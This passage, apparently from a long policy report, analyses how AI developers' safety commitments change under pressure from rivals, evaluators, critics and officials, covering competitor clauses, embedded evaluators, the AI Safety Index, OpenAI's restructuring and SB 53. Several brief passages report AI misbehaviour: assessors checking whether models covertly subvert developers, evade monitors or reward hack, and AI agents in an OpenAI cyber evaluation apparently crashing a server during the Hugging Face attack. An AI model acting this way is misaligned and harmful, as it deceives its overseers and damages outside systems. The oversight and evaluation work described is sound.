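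Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious case to the US government for regulation. Anthropic alone would judge whether a rival met these conditions, and the footnote containing the exception set no standard of evidence.

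This change was easy to miss. Anthropic's changelog describes the notable changes in version 2.0 under eleven headings, none of which mentions competitors. The changelog also doesn't record the footnote being removed at any point before the 2026 rewrite.

The pause commitment that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026 was therefore less unilateral than the company said. The main text applied regardless of what rivals did, but the footnote made an exception if a careless rival caught up. Anthropic gave that situation as its main reason for the rewrite, though the footnote already covered it. The rewrite mattered because it changed what Anthropic must do when it can't tell how careful its rivals are.

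### Three situations in Anthropic's current policy

An appendix to version 3.4 lists three situations in which rivals' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it does. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, even without clear evidence that the lead is gone.

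If there is instead strong evidence that every competitor with such models can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic must at least match their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can.

If even one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match the result, but will not necessarily delay a model. This duty is not limited to highly capable models.

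Suppose four companies are about to build highly capable models. Anthropic and two others have strong safeguards, and the fourth has almost none. Anthropic is not in the lead, so one careless competitor near the frontier is enough to release it from both of its promises to delay.

Anthropic may also proceed when it is unsure which situation applies, because the rewrite reversed the default. It concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell, and says it will use its best judgement.

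The current policy gives outsiders more to examine. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report. It must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The 2024 footnote required Anthropic to acknowledge the risk and lobby, but not to publish a comparison.

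### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the company may adjust its requirements if another provider releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. The framework also requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

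The last condition limits how far two companies can push each other to lower their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI lowers its safeguards to just above those of a careless rival. If the rival has the same clause, it can't use OpenAI's change to justify going lower, because OpenAI is still the more careful of the two. But the least careful company sets the baseline for the others, and it may have no such clause.

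OpenAI could meet the condition about overall risk precisely when that risk is already high, because once one dangerous model is available without safeguards, another may add little to the total.

Google DeepMind's clause is looser because the company does not have to identify a particular careless rival or meet a standard of proof. In the 2025 revisions of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they do little good unless everyone adopts them. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's separate list of industry recommendations, introduced in 2026, follows similar reasoning.

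Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework let the company choose between pausing and adding protocols. Under the 2025 revisions, a model that reaches a critical capability level cannot be generally released until an internal governance body approves a safety case. A weak case can delay release, but the company decides when the case is strong enough.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, is more direct about stopping. Under the framework, Meta stops developing a model if it reaches the critical risk level and the company cannot mitigate the risk. If a model reaches the high level, Meta does not release it until the risk has been reduced. The framework has no explicit clause about competitors.

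However, a model reaches Meta's critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios in the framework. If a rival has already released a model that gives attackers the same help, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable the scenario and that the rule about stopping does not apply. The rival's release would then have loosened Meta's commitment without any change to the text.

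The table uses the 2025 texts for Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Clause | Conduct that matters | Who decides, and on what evidence | Must the company match a more careful rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A bad actor recklessly risks imminent global catastrophe | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | No |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic; no standard of evidence | No |
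| Anthropic, 2026 | No rival is close, all close rivals are careful, or one has a better safeguard | Anthropic; "clear" or "strong" evidence | Yes, but it promises a delay only if all close rivals are careful |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI, after rigorous confirmation | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind; no standard of evidence | No |
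| Meta, 2025 | No explicit clause, but rivals' models may affect what counts as unique | Meta, through its own risk assessment | No |

In every row, the company itself judges how careful its rivals are, even though it gains commercially if it finds them careless. Only the 2023 footnote involved anyone else in that judgment.

### Two companies and one safeguard

An invented example shows why a company might want such a clause. Companies A and B each have an expensive safeguard and must decide whether to keep it. The numbers combine each company's profits with its own share of any harm.

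| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A: −3, B: −3 | A: −9, B: +2 |
| **A drops it** | A: +2, B: −9 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If B keeps its safeguard, A gets −3 by keeping its own and +2 by dropping it. If B drops its safeguard, A gets −9 by keeping its own and −4 by dropping it. A therefore does better by 5 if it drops its safeguard, whatever it expects B to do, and B faces the same numbers. Both companies drop their safeguards and get −4 each, although they would have got −3 each if both had kept them.

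A penalty of more than 5 for dropping the safeguard makes keeping it the better choice for A, whatever B does. With a penalty of 6, if B keeps its safeguard, A gets −3 for keeping its own and −4 for dropping it. If B drops its safeguard, A gets −9 for keeping and −10 for dropping. The penalty could be a fine, but losing customers or staff would have the same effect if the loss were large enough. With a penalty of only 4, both companies would still drop their safeguards, and each would be 4 worse off than with no penalty.

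A conditional promise can work without a penalty. Each company promises to keep the safeguard as long as the other does, and each can see at once whether the other has kept it. If A drops its safeguard, B follows, and A gets −4 instead of the +2 it would get if B kept its own. Both companies therefore keep the safeguard, because they get −3 if both keep it and −4 if both drop it.

This depends on how quickly each company notices that the other has dropped its safeguard. Suppose the numbers are for a full year and B takes six months to notice that A has dropped its safeguard. A gets half of +2 and half of −4, which is −1 in total and better than −3. A does better by dropping the safeguard if B takes more than two months to notice, so even quarterly reports would be too slow in this example.

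If neither company can check on the other, the outcome depends on what each does by default. Under a promise like Anthropic's 2024 footnote, each keeps its safeguard until it concludes that the other has dropped its own. Two honest companies then get −3 each, but an honest company facing a secret cheat gets −9. Under a promise like the 2026 appendix, each proceeds without the safeguard until it has strong evidence that the other is careful. Neither risks the −9, but two honest companies get −4 each because neither can prove its honesty. Anthropic's rewrite therefore protected it against the worst outcome but made the second-worst more likely.

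### What the example leaves out

The companies in the example choose only once, whereas real developers release models repeatedly. If A drops its safeguard and B retaliates in every later round, A gains 5 at first and then loses 1 per round, compared with what it would get if both kept their safeguards. A company that cares equally about every round and expects more than five later ones would therefore do better to keep its safeguard. Repeated releases give companies less reason to do so if they expect one of them to win the race within two or three rounds.

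The conditional promise becomes harder to keep as more companies join. Each company has to check every other, so two companies need two checks and five need twenty, unless they all trust the same evaluator. If each promises to keep its safeguard only while all the others do, one company that drops its safeguard releases the rest from their promises.

The example also assumes that both companies see the same danger. Suppose B thinks the risk is exaggerated and expects only −1 if both drop the safeguard. B prefers that to the −3 it expects if both keep it, so it has no reason to accept the conditional promise, however good the verification. A would need to persuade B that the risk is more serious, or someone would need to penalize dropping the safeguard.

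Companies can also adopt real safeguards to varying degrees, and some safeguards benefit a company enough to justify their expense. The numbers include only the companies' gains and losses, so both companies might be content with an outcome that exposes everyone else to a serious risk.

### A promise to let evaluators in

Rivals can also push each other to make stronger commitments. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

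Agreeing on what the evaluators could publish took longer. Amodei had written that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

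Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports and that it normally redacted confidential information. One person said Anthropic's position in some of the talks had shifted by 8 October.

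A week later, Anthropic announced terms with METR that largely kept Amodei's promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

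Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models from the evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other developers, though it generally tries to share it when an investigation really needs it. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's embedded team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. The team works separately even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

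Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aimed to narrow the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. It linked the programme to both Amodei's pledge and the White House Accord.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and most have weaker rights than METR, which is in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the August Risk Report's section on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The top tier adds employee-like access. Anthropic can therefore describe several organisations as its evaluators, although METR is the only one it has named that has full rights.

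### What METR could publish

METR's October and November reviews of Anthropic show how much a review's terms can matter. The lighter October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, was done under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole text, but it appeared without redactions.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the deeper November investigation, but METR was able to say so and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

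The number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. If an evaluator sees little confidential material, the company has little to remove. Deeper access led to more redactions, but also to a public disagreement with Anthropic about whether an early warning threshold might already have been crossed.

It is unclear whether the November work was done under the October terms. METR said Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than "narrowly defined" categories. The eleven-week investigation must also have begun by late August, well before Anthropic announced the new terms.

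### OpenAI's partial match

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. It gave them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known limits |
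|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of monitoring is planned | The first assessment covers one training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests after initial training | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
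| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo is sending a team of six to examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests provoke it, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it would check how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

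The time on site is also an improvement. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the July breach of Hugging Face had six days in the company's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

But the programme falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be less extensive than the alignment assessment METR proposed. Mother Jones argued that a truly independent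 investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of its scope. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the terms the magazine cites come from OpenAI and the assessors.

Apollo's publication rights are better than its access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its report. It can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

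Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors. He thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, and concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its promises under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. The Accord requires an independent auditor or evaluator but not employee-level access, so OpenAI may be judging itself by the easier of its two promises.

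The other four signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, are also due to hire outside auditors under the Accord, but doing so would not show that they were following Anthropic.

### Why this promise spread quickly

Altman echoed Amodei's statement within a day, but two months later OpenAI had matched only some of its substance. That was still faster than rivals' response to promises to pause. Not all of them adopted a pause commitment as strict as Anthropic's original one, and Anthropic withdrew its own after 29 months.

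Cost explains much of the difference. A company can give six people desks and computer accounts without delaying a model, whereas a pause postpones revenue and may let a rival catch up. In terms of the two-company example, a company gains much less from being the only one to refuse evaluators than from being the only one to drop an expensive safeguard, so a small loss of reputation may be enough to keep it from refusing them.

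The negotiations support this explanation. The companies readily agreed to the principle, which required almost nothing of them, but resisted giving up control over publication, which could expose trade secrets. OpenAI then gave outsiders access to selected runs, models and staff, and kept more control over the rest.

Rivals and the public can also soon tell whether a company has followed others in admitting evaluators, because an evaluator can confirm that it has moved in and describe its terms. It is much harder for them to tell whether a developer has paused its most dangerous training or merely moved it to another team.

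OpenAI also faced pressures other than rivalry. By November it had signed the Accord, suffered several public incidents and, as ITPro reported, been sued by California. It might have admitted assessors even if Anthropic had done nothing. Amodei's pledge probably affected the programme's form and gave critics a standard to judge it by. OpenAI's own framework did not require it to match a more careful rival.

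Antitrust law could also discourage more demanding promises. If rivals agree to delay their products, they restrict what customers can buy, and a competition authority may object even if safety is the motive. Companies that each sign their own contracts with evaluators face much less of this risk. A competitor clause may also avoid some of the risk, because each company announces its own rule without negotiating with the other. However, each company then has to find out what the other is doing.

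Embedded evaluators could eventually help with that. METR now has arrangements at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it could publicly judge both companies against a common standard without passing secrets between them. Those judgements might supply the "strong evidence" that Anthropic's policy requires before it promises to delay alongside careful competitors. OpenAI's pilot is too narrow so far, since one training run and a six-week review of its tests cannot establish how careful the whole company is.

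The proposed ban on evaluators working at two laboratories at once would make such comparisons harder. It would protect trade secrets, but each company would have to rely on a different evaluator's view of its rival. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported a more direct alternative, in which the two companies would test each other's models. That would give each company first-hand evidence about its rival, but only about the models that rival agreed to share.

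## How critics, staff and public officials change the terms

Rivals influence a company's promises because they can take its customers. Campaigners, journalists and employees mostly have to rely on embarrassment or persuasion, but public officials can sometimes use the law. In 2025 and 2026, all of them tried to change what AI developers promise or do. Two state attorneys general had the clearest success. They got OpenAI to accept terms it can't rewrite alone, which they could do because a charity controls OpenAI.

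### Grades for nine companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives AI companies school-style grades for their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for action against the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the index about twice a year to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They used public documents and the companies' survey answers, up to a cutoff of 3 June. The institute's scale runs from 0 points for an F to 4 for an A.

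| Company | Overall grade | Score | Change since winter 2025 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | None | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Down from C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | None | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Up from D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Down from D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | None | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Down from D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Down from D | F |
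| Mistral | F | 0.33 | New to the index | F |

The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause if a model approached certain danger levels. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts". The companies' changes were quite different. Anthropic removed its default promise to stop, while OpenAI kept a halt at the Critical level and added a competitor clause.

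This retreat hardly shows in Anthropic's grades. The company scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) and 2.66 a year later, after it had dropped its pause commitment. The institute used different indicators in the two editions, so a small difference means little. Only one of the six graded areas is about safety frameworks, so a company can weaken its commitments and still keep its grade by disclosing more. Anthropic began publishing much more about its risks when it dropped the commitment.

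The reviewers advised Anthropic to restore its promise about pausing, and the Future of Life Institute listed similar advice for Google DeepMind. Anthropic had apparently still not done so in November.

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered it, though few had shown any interest at first. Five of the nine companies took part, all except Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

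The five companies that answered also have the five highest scores. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a company's score by giving reviewers evidence they would not otherwise see. Either way, the grades seem to matter least to the companies that do worst. xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65 in a year, and the company still didn't answer.

Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. A reviewer who thinks AI could escape human control will probably mark companies harshly on existential safety, where no company scored above D+. Another reviewer, Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That claim is stronger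 than the text of the frameworks supports, since OpenAI's, for instance, still requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm.

The reviewers' outlook is a good reason to distrust the absolute grades. It matters less for the ranking, because the same people graded every company, and even less for the finding about pause commitments, which anyone can check by comparing the texts.

Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, which customers can download, retrain and run themselves. It said these customers can add the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection has some merit where reviewers reward a developer for monitoring its users, because Mistral can't monitor people who run its models on their own computers. But it doesn't explain why Mistral had no safety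 framework, which the company had promised at Seoul under commitments that made no exception for open models.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Watchdogs can put more specific pressure on a company by comparing what it promised with what it published. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025) that the release appeared to violate promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

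According to a timeline from the campaign group PauseAI, Google published its first safety report on the model almost a month after the public could use it, and the report did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, 19 days after the article, Google updated the report to say that "third party external testers" had taken part, but did not name them. PauseAI found that Google's later technical reports, up to June, also did not name the testers or say whether any government had been involved.

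This edit was Google's most concrete reply to the early criticism. It gave readers new information, but not enough to judge whether the testers were independent or to know what they had examined.

PauseAI then recruited 60 British parliamentarians from several parties to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which it published on 29 August. The signatories included the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and the former defence secretary Des Browne, and TIME reported their view that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". A later copy of PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists three more parliamentarians.

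PauseAI said that the late report violated the spirit of Google's promise at Seoul to assess risks and be open about them. The Seoul text set no deadline for reporting on a model, so the delay did not break its explicit terms. PauseAI also alleged an explicit violation, because Google would not say whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked. Signatories had promised to explain what part outsiders played in their assessments, so this silence is harder to defend than the delay.

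According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), UK parliamentarians asked Google to clarify its commitments on deployment and on working with government testers, and to set a timetable for safety reports on all future models. The request about deployment matters because developers often let the public try a model before they call it finished. If only the release of the finished version counts as deployment, a company can let millions of people use a model for weeks before publishing a safety report and still say the report is on time.

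It's hard to trace any change to the letter. Six months later, Google was in a dispute over Gemini 3 that a clear public rule about which releases require a report would probably have settled. The press coverage, by contrast, may have led to the April edit, though Google might have made it anyway.

The parliamentarians could not make Google answer. They could have proposed a law, but signing an open letter gave them little more leverage than other critics had. Two American officials had much more leverage over OpenAI when it needed something from them.

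### How a charity's regulators got OpenAI's signature

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later built a business under the nonprofit's control. In 2024, news emerged that OpenAI wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the original plan, the nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business.

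In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets there. Either official could therefore have challenged the restructuring, and an objection could have delayed or stopped it.

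Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's mission and plans.

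OpenAI changed the plan that year and agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. Negotiations over the details ran until late October. Bonta's office and OpenAI then signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Jennings announced that she would not object, in return for a similar list of commitments. The main safety terms in the California agreement follow, with the weak point of each.

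| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duties | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The agreement doesn't define "safety and security" |
| Approval | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on these matters | OpenAI has not published the contract that grants this right |
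| Stopping a release | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee never has to use this power |
| The committee's chair | The chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and can attend all the company's board meetings | Other members may sit on both boards |
| Changes | OpenAI gives the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | The clause gives him notice, not a veto |

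OpenAI also promised to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and others, to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and to make senior staff available to Bonta's office every quarter.

These terms determine who makes OpenAI's safety decisions and whose interests count. They set no capability threshold and require no particular safeguard. OpenAI can still rewrite the Preparedness Framework without asking either state, but it can't remove the committee's power to stop a release that the revised framework would allow.

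OpenAI probably can't take this power away from the committee, because the agreement says the committee "will continue to have" it. But the agreement also mentions possible changes to the committee's authority, so OpenAI might argue that it can narrow the committee's role as long as it gives notice. The nonprofit also controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up. A change of control would require 21 days' notice to California.

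Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. This is the main difference from a safety framework, which the developer can replace on its own. But the agreement sets no fines and applies only to the parties that signed it. A campaigner, employee or customer who thinks OpenAI has broken a term can complain to an attorney general but apparently can't enforce the agreement in court, so its strength depends on how closely the attorney general in office monitors OpenAI.

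### What the campaigners did not get

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, called it a major loss for the public. OpenAI had removed a profit cap that limited how much investors could gain if the company became extremely powerful. The nonprofit kept full control only over safety and security. Nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people overseeing the business also run it. The campaigners did acknowledge one gain, the shares the nonprofit received, which are now worth close to $200 billion and can be used for grants.

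Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Another coalition, which includes the Economic Security Project, later asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public. It also asked him to examine whether the nonprofit's governance was independent enough.

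Weissman's criticism now needs some qualification. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. So the committee does use its authority, but it had much of that authority before the agreement. The public doesn't know when or why it asked for the delays, and the agreement may have preserved this practice rather than created it.

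Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI against 20 terms in September 2026. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on another eight, where it had found no sign of a breach. It considered three potentially breached: the directors' duty to consider only the mission, the resources for the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's board. The remaining four were uncertain, partly met or not yet due.

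The public has to presume a long list of things, which is itself a problem. The public can see that OpenAI's headquarters is still in San Francisco, but not whether its leaders meet Bonta's staff or what they discuss. The campaigners also found no sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. All the committee's members are part-time.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows that serious events can unfold without a decision by the board. On 27 June, OpenAI's incident responders connected suspicious activity by AI agents to a cyber evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Staff probably made these choices. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about them, and a duty on directors can't do much about a danger they don't know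 about.

Bonta opened an investigation. Around the start of October he demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, which can apply to companies that never signed an agreement with the state. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had identified the same problem and that the suit appeared to single it out.

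### The bosses signed too

Employees could have the most influence over a developer's promises, because they know more than campaigners about what happens inside the company and its best researchers are hard to replace. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees made a joint request, but they addressed it to the US government rather than to their employers.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement, employees of several AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control them. They wrote that society may need to buy time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace.

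The AI workers' open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this let people sign even if they doubted that the time to slow down had come. The approach seems to have worked, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter had more than 1,200 signatures the day after it appeared on 28 July.

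Many of the signatories were in charge of the work they described. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division and senior people at Google DeepMind. This is an unusual case of staff pressure because Amodei, for example, didn't need to persuade Anthropic's leadership that the issue was serious.

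The comments beside the signatures show less agreement than the number of signatures implies. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI was much more alarmed. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes him as writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

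OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Anthropic pointed to its earlier research on AI that improves itself. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

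The companies could endorse the statement while giving up almost nothing, because the signatories had asked nothing of them. The statement also supports Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pause commitment, that one company can't sensibly stop alone. No safety framework is known to have changed because of the statement. Its clearest effect was to show that researchers at rival companies had the same fear, which should make it easier for each company to propose a joint slowdown without looking weak.

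### Who gets the credit

Public support for pacing grew quickly afterwards. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that on 4 September three state legislators asked the laboratories to negotiate an independently verified pact on the pace of development. Amodei published his proposal on 12 September. By the end of that day the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

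The staff statement might have helped cause this, but so might the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. He raised the possibility of pacing AI development on a podcast the same day the statement came out, so the employees shouldn't get much credit for a view he was already expressing.

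The index's effect is similarly hard to isolate. Tegmark suggested that it was influencing companies, but his own institute offered approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe as another explanation for their fuller frameworks. Both could have contributed, since a company facing a legal deadline has to publish something, and its staff may consult the index when deciding what to include.

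The campaigns were also connected. Encode's president graded companies for the index, two Encode staff members helped write Not For Private Gain's review of OpenAI, and Encode helped arrange the staff statement. When several of these groups describe the same problem, they may not have reached that conclusion separately.

OpenAI's restructuring is easier to trace. Jennings wrote that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. Bonta also said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) that his office had secured safety concessions. Both had a political interest in claiming success, but they also had the power to object, they made the terms a condition of not objecting, and OpenAI signed a document containing those terms. The campaigners' influence is less certain. Jennings began her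 review six months before the April petition, so the petition can't have caused the review, though it may have made a weak settlement harder for either official to accept.

OpenAI's decision to admit embedded assessors is harder to trace to one cause, because it followed pressure from several sources. The company's internal records might show whether Bonta's subpoena mattered more than Anthropic's example. A lawsuit made Kolter's testimony about the delayed models public, and Bonta's case may reveal similar evidence.

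## Laws that hold companies to frameworks they write themselves

The attorneys general could set terms for OpenAI because a charity controls it. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has also allowed the state's attorney general to penalise any large developer that breaks its own safety framework.

SB 53 makes companies' promises enforceable but lets the companies write most of them. It followed a failed attempt at more direct regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group on how to regulate the most capable models.

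### Ten subjects to describe

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The company and its affiliates must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

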